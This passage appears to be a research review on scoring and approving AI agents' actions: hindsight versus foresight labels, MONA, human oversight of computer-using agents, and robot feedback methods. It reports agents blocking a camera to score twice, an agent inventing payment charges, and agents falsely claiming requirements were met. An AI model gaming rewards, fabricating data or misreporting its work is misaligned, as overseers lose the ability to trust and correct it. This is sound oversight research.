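Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied approval scores that come from a fitted model instead of a perfect source. In a small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the original results, agents used this trick in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. After MONA with perfect approval, they never used it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never used the trick, but it behaved as intended in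 only 11.9% of games.

That agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most versions only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Why a few outcomes miss a rare harm

Hindsight is most useful when raters predict badly and the result is quick and easy to verify. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest judging outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and judging the process otherwise.

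A few outcomes don't fully measure an action that rarely causes harm. In the original backups example, deletion gains 1 unit and has a 1% chance of losing 50, so it is worth +0.5 on average. Even if raters accurately score 20 such deletions after seeing what happened, their average score may differ from +0.5.

| Losses among 20 deletions | Probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | +1 |
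| One | 17% | −1.5 |
| Two or more | 2% | −4 or lower |

The probability in the top row is 0.99²⁰. None of the possible averages is close to +0.5, and the most likely one is the score a rater would give if they overlooked the danger. Hiring more raters won't help, because they would all score the same 20 outcomes.

A short record also makes it hard to distinguish a safe agent from a reckless one. If each deletion had a 4% chance of causing a loss, which would make deletion a mistake, 20 deletions would still produce no losses 44% of the time. A developer needs 299 deletions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss at the 1% rate, and about 400 to reduce the typical error in the average score to 0.25. Even then, the record is complete only if enough time has passed for someone to notice a missing file.

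Foresight labels can account for a loss that has not happened yet if the rater thinks of it and estimates its likelihood reasonably well. For rare and serious harms, it therefore makes sense to collect scores in advance and use outcomes pooled over many runs to estimate how often they occur.

### AI judges with and without the rest of the run

The effect of when the score is collected depends on which question is asked. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, using AI models as judges. Some were "decision models", which return a choice or a score instead of text, and others were general language models set up to do the same.

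The tasks came from two text-based simulations. In ALFWorld, an agent does household jobs such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. In WebShop, it searches for and buys a product that fits a description. The judge scored every action in a run, seeing either the whole run or only the steps up to that action. It answered one of two questions: whether the task would succeed after the action, or whether the action had helped achieve the goal.

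The researchers then used scores from one judge, a commercial model called JEV, to train a small language model. They added JEV's scores to the usual reward for finishing the task. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded.

| What JEV saw | What it had to answer | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, outcome reward only | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Steps so far | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
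| Steps so far | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

When JEV had only the steps so far, the two questions worked about equally well. The choice of question mattered once JEV had the whole run, because "Will the task succeed?" then has the same answer for every action, so the scores are little help in identifying useful actions. With that question, JEV scored actions that completed part of the task an average of only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing, on a scale from 0 to 1. When JEV had to judge whether each action helped, the gap was 0.36.

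One run shows how JEV's scores improved when it was given the whole run. The agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but it put the mug there cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. Given only the steps up to each action, JEV scored putting the cold mug in the cabinet at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Given the whole run, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.76. The microwave step deserved the higher score, but 0.60 was still fairly high for putting the mug away too early.

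JEV completed 42.9% of the household tasks when it chose the actions itself, far fewer than the agent it helped to train. Recognising a useful step afterwards seems to be easier than choosing one in advance. The same may be true of people, but the study offers no direct evidence of this because all its raters were AI models.

The advantage of the best combination over judges that saw only the steps so far is also uncertain. On the household tasks it was about four percentage points, which is five or six tasks if the test set had 140, as the reported percentages suggest. The researchers tested each trained agent three times, but this doesn't show how much the results would change if the agent were trained again. The figures for training without a judge came from an earlier paper.

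These results are consistent with the case for MONA. The simulators reliably check whether a mug is hot, and a small agent has little opportunity to fake that. The household tasks also involve little luck, so an action that helped was usually a good choice. In the backup example, however, a rater who sees that somebody needed a deleted file will naturally answer that the deletion did not help, even if it was the right decision. Asking "Did the action help?" therefore encourages outcome bias in any task where good decisions sometimes turn out badly.

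### Lessons that agents draw from bad luck

Some AI agents write a note after each run and read it before the next. The note is a kind of hindsight judgment, and in *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether agents mistake bad luck for a bad decision when they write it.

The study used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. In records of at least 180 runs per tool, the better tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent had used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, either a success or a temporary failure. One of 11 AI models wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the records and the previous result, and chose a tool for the next run.

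When the better tool failed by chance in this experiment, models that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models that read an irrelevant note instead chose it 0.4% of the time, although they had the same records and the same information about the failure. When the worse tool succeeded by chance, the lesson had almost no effect. Models then chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% of the time with the irrelevant note.

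Some of the 11.6% may not be a mistake. The effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks that stated that failures were independent one-off events, and about 18 points in the other half, where a model could reasonably suspect that the tool had developed a fault. Models also differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading a lesson from a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

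Nakayashiki also tried telling the writer to judge the decision only on what was known before the outcome. This reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5% on average, but made no real difference for one model, Mistral Large 4. The rate fell to 3.1% with a different instruction, which was the same after successes and failures and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change.

The reminder resembles the judge's warning in the drawbridge experiment, which hardly affected the mock jurors. Jurors and AI models may fail to ignore an outcome for different reasons, but a designer can collect the score before revealing the outcome so that neither has to ignore it.

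### A two-stage form

A form can ask about the decision and the result separately, in that order. For the backups, it might read as follows.

1. **Before the outcome.** "Here is what the agent knew and what it checked. In 10 of the last 1,000 deletions like this one, somebody later needed a file. How likely is that here? How good was the decision to delete?" The form then locks both answers.
2. **After the outcome.** "Here is what happened. How good or bad was this result for the company? Did it reveal a danger that the agent could have discovered beforehand? If so, how?"

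With accurate raters, the form would produce these scores:

| What happened | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checked, and nobody needed a file | +0.9 | +1 |
| Agent checked, and somebody needed a file | +0.9 | −49 |
| Agent didn't check, and nobody needed a file | +0.5 | +1 |
| Agent didn't check, and somebody needed a file | +0.5 | −49 |

A single hindsight score would treat the careful and careless agents alike whenever they were equally lucky. The decision score distinguishes them and is better for training when luck plays a large part. Averaging it with the result score for each action would reintroduce the effect of luck. The result scores should instead be recorded and used to update the loss rate that later raters see and the estimate of how bad a loss is.

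The evidence is strongest for locking the decision score first, because an outcome can't influence a score that already exists. Locking only a forecast would not be enough, because estimating the likelihood in advance did not significantly reduce the outcome's effect on negligence judgments in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments. Their results with an expert's probability estimate support showing raters the recorded rate.

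The reason for a separate result score is less direct. Without one, a rater may record a disaster in the decision score. Asking about an avoidable danger lets raters report what they legitimately learned from the outcome. A developer should keep the answer as a separate correction and leave the original score unchanged, because hindsight bias can make almost any danger look discoverable.

None of the experiments described here tested the whole form, with people or with AI judges. Raters who have just locked in a score might play down a bad result to stay consistent, in which case different people should fill in the second stage. It is also unknown whether an agent trained on the locked scores would perform better than one trained on ordinary foresight or hindsight labels. The first stage still depends on the rater's predictions, and the recorded rate corrects only some of the errors in those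 predictions.

The form can also fail if the first stage reveals the outcome. A log that ends in an error message does this, and so does a review queue made up entirely of complaints, because raters soon learn that every case in it went wrong. The developer should end the log at the decision and mix in cases that ended well.

Following up every action would be expensive, and a refused action has no outcome to follow up. A random sample of completed actions is enough to learn how ordinary results affect users, but it will miss most of the rare losses. The developer should record every serious loss it learns of and divide the total by the number of all deletions, not just those in the sample.

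## Scoring and approving the actions of computer-using agents

Computer-using agents operate ordinary software for people by clicking, typing and running commands. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of Magentic-UI, which is a good example of what the person in charge sees. The user first gets a plan and can edit it. While the agent works, one panel lists its actions in words and another shows its browser. Before an action that can't be undone, the agent stops and asks for approval.

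The table gives invented examples of what such a request can leave out.

| Request | Hidden later steps | Hidden effects on others | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Place order" | The agent will charge the order to the wrong budget | A colleague has already ordered the same item | Easily before shipping, with more trouble afterwards |
| Run a command that deletes a folder | A nightly job that reads the folder will fail | Another team keeps its only copy there | Only if a separate copy exists |
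| Send a message to a group | The agent will treat any reply as permission to continue | Some members shouldn't see the attachment | Perhaps for two minutes, but people may already have read it |

The time limits in the last column come from Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024). In *From Interaction to Impact*, they worked with 12 specialists to classify the consequences of actions in phone apps. They began with three levels of reversibility: reversible in one step, reversible in several steps, or impossible to reverse without outside help. The specialists persuaded them that reversibility also depends on how much time has passed and what has happened since. Even after an action is reversed, it can leave traces, such as a notification someone has already received.

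Later steps are hard to foresee because an agent's mistakes often look normal. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 619 failed runs by six agents. About four-fifths of the failures began with a mistake in perceiving the situation, planning, or judging when to stop. These mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became visible only at the final step. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and made up charges at step 14. The false figures ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post. Someone asked to approve the post would have had no reason to suspect the figures. The study included only tasks that an agent had failed in all three attempts, so easier tasks may produce different mistakes.

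### Agreement on when to interrupt an agent

Raters who can't see most of the consequences may disagree about which actions need attention. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three trained annotators the same instructions and the same recording of a coding agent fixing a bug. For each of the agent's 56 actions, the annotators marked whether someone should have made the agent pause, reflect or clarify something.

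| Annotators | Actions each flagged | Flagged by both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 and 6 | 3 | 0.35 |
| A and C | 8 and 15 | 3 | 0.09 |
| B and C | 6 and 15 | 0 | −0.18 |

No action got a flag from all three annotators. The kappas are low even though they often gave the same answer, because most of those answers were "no flag". A and B agreed on 86% of the actions, but two people flagging 8 and 6 actions at random would agree on 78%.

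The annotators also differed over what the agent should do. C chose "clarify" for 13 of 15 flags, while A and B each chose it only twice. One annotator first flagged 53 of the 56 actions, then started again after Modgil explained that interruptions should be rare. The kappas come from one run with few flags, so their exact values could easily differ in another run, but a developer still should not treat one annotator's flags as the correct answers.

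People agreed much more about whether an agent had completed its task. Hu and colleagues had graduate students in AI judge finished runs, and for three of the agents, a second student independently judged 30% of the runs. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.77 to 0.88.

The difference in timing doesn't by itself explain this gap, because the tasks were very different. Hu's annotators had a checklist for each task and gave one overall verdict per run, while Modgil's annotators had to apply a general rule to each of 56 actions. Modgil's annotators also saw each command's output in a finished recording, so they were not purely forecasting. To isolate the effect of timing, a researcher could ask two groups whether someone should have stopped the agent at step 20, and show only one group what happened next.

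Agreement can also vary between questions that people answer at the same time. Zhang and colleagues had pairs of trained annotators classify actions in phone apps from a description and a series of screenshots. The pairs agreed 95.0% of the time on an action's overall impact, but only 55.5% on its reversibility. Agreement on impact may have been high partly because many of the actions were harmless browsing, which is easy to classify.

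For the impact question, annotators rated how they would feel about the agent acting alone. They chose "minimal" if they would let it proceed, "moderate" if they would want to confirm the action, and "significant" if they would want to take over. Raters can therefore agree that an action makes them uneasy while disagreeing about whether it can be undone. Where possible, a rating form should get information about reversibility from the software.

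### Approval rates and missed errors

Approval rates don't measure how many harmful requests users catch. At the 97% rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's permission prompts, users refuse 30 of every 1,000 requests. If 10 of those 1,000 are harmful, the 30 refusals could include anywhere from none to all 10.

To measure error detection, researchers need tasks in which they know what the agent got wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes visibly failed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks that could not expose the defect, and others misread evidence of it. Participants often missed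 these defects even when they were highly confident, so adding a confidence question to an approval form would be a poor way to find the approvals that need a second look.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking. One said they checked the system's work at first, then handed tasks over once it seemed to be doing well. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it leaves people least attentive after a long run of successes. In the backups example, a user would on average see 99 harmless deletions for each one that caused a loss.

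Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw similar lapses in their first study, in which 12 people used Magentic-UI for everyday tasks. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent estimated a child's price it couldn't find. Only three of the users noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order, though the order contained only two.

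These studies measured whether people recognised mistakes in work the agent had already done. Predicting the consequences of an action is a different and probably harder task, because the evidence does not exist yet.

Supervising an agent can improve results without improving people's understanding. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this with websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a pre-ticked box that shared their data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on eight more by watching recordings of it. The study counted letting the recording play as approval and skipping ahead as disagreement.

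Under supervision, the share of people who avoided the manipulation was higher in 10 of the 16 tasks, unchanged in four and lower in two. (The paper's text gives 14 improvements, but its results table shows 10.) For the pre-ticked box, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so the percentages for individual tasks are rough.

Yet people noticed less manipulation when supervising, reporting none 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose. Much of the improvement came from people stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Operator also avoided some of the tricks itself. The experiment therefore supports supervision as a way to prevent some harm, but it provides no evidence that supervisors became better at predicting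 harm.

### Plans, requirements and assumptions

Reviewing a plan lets the user object before the agent acts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, so they seem to engage more with plans. But in many of those cases, users may simply prefer another approach rather than expect the plan to do harm.

A plan can't include decisions that arise only during the work, such as what to do when a website doesn't list a child's price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

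Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display to make such decisions visible. It listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions the agent had made. Each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve people judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Standard display | New display |
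|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The counts in the second row follow from the researchers' reported averages. People accepted just as many wrong answers with the new display, and accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two fewer correct ones. They rejected wrong answers faster but were more confident when they accepted one. With only 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

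One likely reason for the extra confidence is that the display relied on the agent's own account. If the agent falsely reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a green tick next to it.

In an earlier comparison of three simpler displays, people recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the steps seemed reasonable, much as a coherent story can make an outcome seem more likely. This suggests showing raters which facts the agent failed to find instead of a tidier account of what it did.

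### Classifying actions by impact

Classifying actions could reduce the number of prompts, because users would need to approve only serious actions. They would then have more time for each decision.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI models could classify actions by their impact. Given the screenshots, GPT-4 matched the human impact ratings 26% of the time without the classification scheme and 51% of the time with it. Adding examples with step-by-step reasoning raised this to 58%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, fell from 56% to 43% when given the scheme alone. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

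This experiment tested how well models reproduced people's ratings. The researchers did not compare the ratings or the models' answers with what happened after an action. They also did not test whether seeing the categories helped people predict what would happen.

The classification may be more useful as a list of facts to put in the prompt. For a deletion, the prompt could state who else has access to the folder, whether a separate copy exists, and how long the user has to restore the files. The software can often look up these facts, so the rater wouldn't have to guess.

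### Previews, dry runs and predicted screens

A preview shows what an action would change, such as the full text of a message and everyone who would receive it. A dry run reports what a command would do without carrying it out. Neither may be available for a click, but a model can predict the next screen, much as simulated hindsight predicts a shopper's outcome.

All three can correct a mistaken belief about the immediate effect. A user who thinks a command will delete 20 old files may refuse it when the dry run lists 2,000. But the list won't show that an auditor will ask for one of the files in March. The hidden mistakes that Hu and colleagues found typically became apparent only after many steps, so a preview of the next step would have missed most of them.

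A predicted screen can also be wrong, like any simulated outcome, for example by showing a confirmation page when the click will fail.

None of the user studies described here tested whether these tools improve people's predictions. A developer could test this by asking users, with and without the preview, what a command will change, then running it in a disposable copy of the system to check their answers. The questions should cover later consequences too, since a clear preview of the first step might make people overconfident about the rest.

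### What undo changes

Being able to undo an action reduces the harm from a wrong prediction but doesn't make the prediction more accurate. Suppose the agent moves the old backups to a recovery area for 30 days before erasing them, and 80% of the people who will ever need a file ask for it in that time. If restoring a file involves almost no loss, the average loss when somebody needs one falls from 50 units to 10.

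| Rater's prediction | Score without undo | Score with undo |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (1% chance) | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Chance too high (4%) | −1 | +0.6 |
| Chance too high and loss doubled | −3 | +0.2 |

All three raters now approve the deletion, although none of them forecasts any better than before. Deletion is now worthwhile unless the chance of needing a file exceeds 10%, where the limit used to be 2%. The files still take up space for 30 days, so the company has to wait for the benefit.

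The calculation depends on the undo working. Restoring a file doesn't correct a report that someone wrote without it, and people who read a message will still remember it after it's deleted. Undoing the latest step also helps little when the mistake came much earlier. In 67% of repair attempts involving several applications, the agents Hu and colleagues tested never went back to the application where the error began. They often corrected only what was on the screen. In the subscription audit, that would have fixed the draft post but left the false memo in place.

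### Repairing harm that has already happened

When an action can't simply be reversed, someone has to choose among imperfect repairs. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected people's preferences about such repairs in two separate sets of ratings, one of written plans and the other of videos of completed attempts.

For the first set, 230 people with programming skills read about harm that an agent had caused and compared two written recovery plans. They scored each plan on eight qualities, including speed, likelihood of success and the risk of new harm, then chose the one they would want in that situation. Nobody had carried out the plans, so these were foresight labels. The researchers collected choices on 1,130 pairs of plans. Two people judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low (kappa of 0.15).

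People tended to choose plans they considered fast and narrowly focused. With the other qualities held constant, an extra point for speed on the five-point scale raised a plan's odds of being chosen by 29%, while an extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by 27%. A plan's rated likelihood of success made no significant difference. That is surprising if people were choosing by expected results, though the ratings of different qualities may be too closely correlated to separate their effects.

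Li and colleagues trained a small reward model on these choices and tested it on 50 recovery tasks in a virtual computer. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten plans and the reward model selected one for the agent to follow. In a second version of the test, another language model selected the plan using a written list of the eight qualities. In a third, the agent worked without this selection step.

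In the second set of ratings, thirty raters compared the results. They read what had gone wrong, watched videos of two agents trying to repair it, and described what each agent had completed before choosing between the two. Their instructions were to ignore failed attempts and to count harmful actions against the agent.

Raters preferred the agent guided by the reward model to the unguided agent about 67% of the time, and the agent guided by the written list about 61%. The difference between the two guided agents was within the margin of error, and an AI judge ranked them in the opposite order.

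The preferences about written plans therefore changed which plan the agent followed, and people who watched the agent's repairs judged them to be better. The researchers used the video ratings only to rank the systems, not to train them. These results are encouraging evidence that foresight labels can contain useful information even when individual raters often disagree. But they don't show that anyone became better at predicting consequences, because the researchers didn't compare people's forecasts for a plan with what happened when an agent carried it out.

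Some of the improvement may also come from both evaluations favouring speed. People who read the plans preferred fast ones, and the instructions for the videos made speed the tiebreaker when two agents achieved the same result.

Asking raters to describe completed actions is a sensible precaution against crediting an agent for repairs it only attempted. Whether this improves their choices is unknown, because every rater had to do it and the researchers used the descriptions mainly to check that raters were paying attention. The final question also combined the quality of the agent's decisions with their results, while the two-stage form would separate them.

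Even a rater who watches the whole video sees only part of the outcome. In one task, an agent had posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public channel. It then deleted the message, checked who still had access and shared the file again in the right place. The rater can confirm all of that from the video, but has to guess whether anyone copied the file before the agent deleted the message.

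## Scoring the actions of robots and vehicles

Unlike some file deletions, a collision cannot be undone. Robots and vehicles also act faster than people can score them. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the typical delay between an event and a person's score for it at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would have made about 6 to 24 more decisions by the time the score arrived.

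People scoring physical actions also have to predict how objects and other people will move, such as whether a cup will slip or a cyclist will turn. They could wait for the outcome instead, but any harm would already have happened. Researchers have therefore tried letting people score an action before the robot takes it, or simulating its consequences.

### Rewarding what a robot is about to do

Algorithms that learn from rewards normally treat a reward as feedback on something the learner has already done. A user study in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) found that people training a simulated robot also used rewards to guide what it did next. Suppose a trainer sees a robot turn towards a cup and presses "good" to encourage it to pick the cup up. An algorithm that applies rewards only to past actions will credit the turn, and the robot may learn to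 keep turning towards cups.

Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that people could guide its next action. In a second user study, its learning improved significantly on several measures.

In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012), a robot spoke the name of its next action, such as "left", while carrying out the current one. The trainer had one pair of buttons for scoring the current action and another for scoring the planned one. The algorithm stored each score for a planned action together with that action and the predicted situation in which the robot would take it.

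The researchers compare this to someone's alarm when a child walks towards a dangerous street. The alarm is a useful warning because it comes before any harm is done. A robot that announces its plans could likewise learn to avoid a catastrophe without first causing one.

This was a prototype, and the researchers had not yet compared training with and without the announcements. An announcement also leaves much of the prediction to the trainer, who can't tell from "Forward" whether the robot will stop before the stairs. If the robot mispredicts where it will be, the algorithm will attach the score to the wrong situation.

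### Scores that change with the robot's skill

People's scores also depend on how well the learner has been doing. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In its first two runs, the dog either cut through the green squares, took a needlessly long route around them, or took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, it always took the long route. The table shows how people scored the first step of that run, on a scale from −50 to 50.

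| Dog's first two runs | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step got praise from people who had seen the dog do worse and criticism from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

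$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Q and V are the same expected totals as in the regret model, except that they assume the learner follows its current policy, π, instead of the best possible behaviour. Suppose cutting through the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +4 for a dog that usually cuts through and −4 for one that usually takes the best route.

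The results fit this model only loosely. Under the model, a dog that always takes the detour should score about 0 for taking it again, because it gains and loses nothing, but people gave it −18.3. They may have been punishing a lack of progress. The experiment also doesn't show that people were predicting the dog's future, because just comparing the step with the two earlier runs could produce a similar pattern.

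MacGlashan and colleagues built these changing scores into an algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). It changes the learner's policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The numbers θ determine the policy, α sets the size of the change, and f is the trainer's score. A positive score makes the action more likely in that situation, and a negative score makes it less likely. The algorithm therefore still works if the trainer praises a mediocre action early on and criticises it later.

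An earlier method, TAMER, instead treats each score as an estimate of what the action is worth. In one demonstration, a robot had learned from many rapid rewards to stay still near a ball. When it later got a single reward for staying, it began to move, because the smaller reward had lowered its estimate of what staying was worth.

COACH allowed for the trainer's reaction time by applying each score to the action taken six decisions (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, and gave less weight to the actions before that. A small wheeled robot learned five behaviours this way, including following a ball, each in under two minutes. It learned only three with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the test doesn't show how well COACH works for ordinary users.

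COACH also has theoretical weaknesses. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally under three kinds of feedback, including scores that follow the advantage function. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges under all three.

The dog experiment implies that scores for different versions of a robot may not be comparable. A reward model fitted to all of them could rate behavior as good when it was only better than the previous month's. Designers should at least record which version each score refers to. Showing raters the same reference video every time might also keep their standard steady, though MacGlashan and colleagues did not test this.

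### Labelling imagined behaviour before the robot acts

Scoring a robot while it learns still requires it to try things, and some of them may be dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed collecting the labels on imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. The developer records how the environment responds to a variety of actions and fits a model that predicts what each action leads to.
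2. An algorithm uses this model to create imagined behaviours that would be informative to label.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The developer fits a reward model to the labels, and the algorithm creates new examples based on what that model has learned.
5. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, the robot uses both models to plan its actions.

In the second step, the algorithm creates four kinds of examples: those for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain, those that differ from examples already labelled, those with the lowest predicted reward, and those with the highest. The low-reward examples supply more cases of danger. Some of the high-reward examples will be bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and the person can correct these errors before a robot exploits them.

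The most informative example may be physically impossible or impossible to understand. ReQueST therefore chooses the imagined trajectory τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

J measures how well the trajectory serves one of the four purposes, and p is how likely the trajectory is under the learned model of the environment. A larger λ produces more realistic examples.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a car-racing video game seen from above. A label of "good" meant driving onto a new patch of road, "unsafe" meant leaving the road, and "neutral" meant returning to a patch already visited. Cars trained with ReQueST drove better than those trained on labels for real driving in the game, which seldom included leaving the road. Of the four kinds of example, those with the lowest predicted reward contributed most, because they showed the car leaving the road as quickly as possible.

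Realistic examples worked best in the racing game, but unrealistic ones worked best in a simpler navigation task, where an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. Examples that ignored what the agent could reach from its starting point let the reward model learn about the trap before the test. Agents trained on labels for real behaviour had not learned about it and failed 75% of the time. When the test started from the same place as training, however, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used those labels, and sometimes did worse.

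Simulated users supplied all of these labels by applying the correct rule, so they never misread a picture or misjudged a danger. The results support choosing examples carefully, but they don't show that people can judge imagined examples well. In the racing game, some of the unrestricted examples were incomprehensible, so a human rater could hardly have labelled them.

### What happened with human contractors

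Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with feedback from people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent saw a simulated 3D arena in first person and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it could fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid danger. The researchers used recordings of this exploration to train a model that generates video of what the agent would see after a given series of actions. Contractors then spent 10 hours scoring 700 generated clips by drawing a curve that rose and fell with the quality of each moment. Each clip showed less than a second of motion but took about 90 seconds to score, which gave people time to judge movements they could not have scored live.

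| Training method | Apples collected, out of 3 | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3 | More than 900, even in the best case |
| ReQueST | About 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer |
| None (random movement) | About 1 | – |

The falls recorded for ReQueST were all mistakes by contractors exploring the arena. Removing those recordings and repeating the process did not significantly change the finished agent's safety. The agent could therefore learn to avoid the edge even when the video model's training data contained no falls, probably because people gave low scores to moments near the edge.

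When people could only label moments good, neutral or unsafe, instead of giving detailed scores, the agent barely managed to collect one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being collected, so the simpler labels contained little information about the task.

But the curves also rewarded getting close to an apple, so an agent that maximised them would have stood beside it forever. Marklund and colleagues described the same failure, in which training rewards a promising situation as if it were the goal. Rahtz and colleagues avoided it by programming a large bonus for when a nearby apple disappeared.

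The contractors also had instructions to give higher scores closer to an apple and negative scores near a danger. The study therefore shows that people can apply a rule to generated video, but not that they can work out for themselves which movements are dangerous.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that some real dangers have no warning zone. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so raters can't teach it to avoid dropping the cup by marking down the moments before the fall. They suggest recording people dropping plastic cups and hope the model's predictions will generalize to porcelain ones. Other tasks, such as flying a helicopter, may need experts to record the safe examples. The study did not use a physical robot.

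### Whether a vivid prediction is a better one

With a generated video, the rater doesn't have to imagine the result but relies on the video model's prediction. Rahtz and colleagues trained their model to match real video pixel by pixel. Its predictions stayed coherent over many steps, and even showed a gate opening when the agent stepped on a button. But a prediction can have a small pixel error and still be seriously wrong. Each frame had 6,912 pixels (96 × 72), so an object covering 5 × 5 pixels would take up less than 0.4% of the picture. A model could leave that object out entirely and still have a low pixel error.

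A more useful test is how often the model correctly predicts the events that decide the score. Suppose a robot carries 1,000 cups and drops 10. The video model also predicts 10 drops, but only 4 of those match real drops. The overall rate is right, yet raters would see a safe delivery in 6 of the 10 cases where the robot dropped the cup. Developers should therefore compare predictions with results case by case, and report missed accidents and false alarms separately.

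Realism itself can also influence raters. A convincing video of a crash might make crashes seem more likely, as imagining one can, and this may have happened in the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues. Raters who give higher estimates after watching such a video are not necessarily more accurate.

Moral dilemmas raise a similar problem. Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to illustrate informative examples. In it, someone must choose between letting a train hit several people and pulling a lever to divert it so that it hits one. If people choose differently in virtual reality than on paper, the difference doesn't show which choice reflects better judgment, because the dilemma fixes the consequences in advance and leaves no prediction to check. Virtual reality may make people appreciate the deaths more fully, or it may just make them reluctant to touch the lever.

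To find out whether vividness improves accuracy, a researcher would need cases with known outcomes. Three groups could judge the same recorded traffic encounters, some of which ended in a collision. One group would read a description, another would watch a video, and a third would experience the encounter in virtual reality. Each version would stop before the outcome, and people would estimate the chance of a collision. The vivid formats would have improved people's judgment if they raised estimates only for the encounters that ended in a collision, but would only have made people more worried if they raised all the estimates equally.

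### Simulating a crash that a driver prevented

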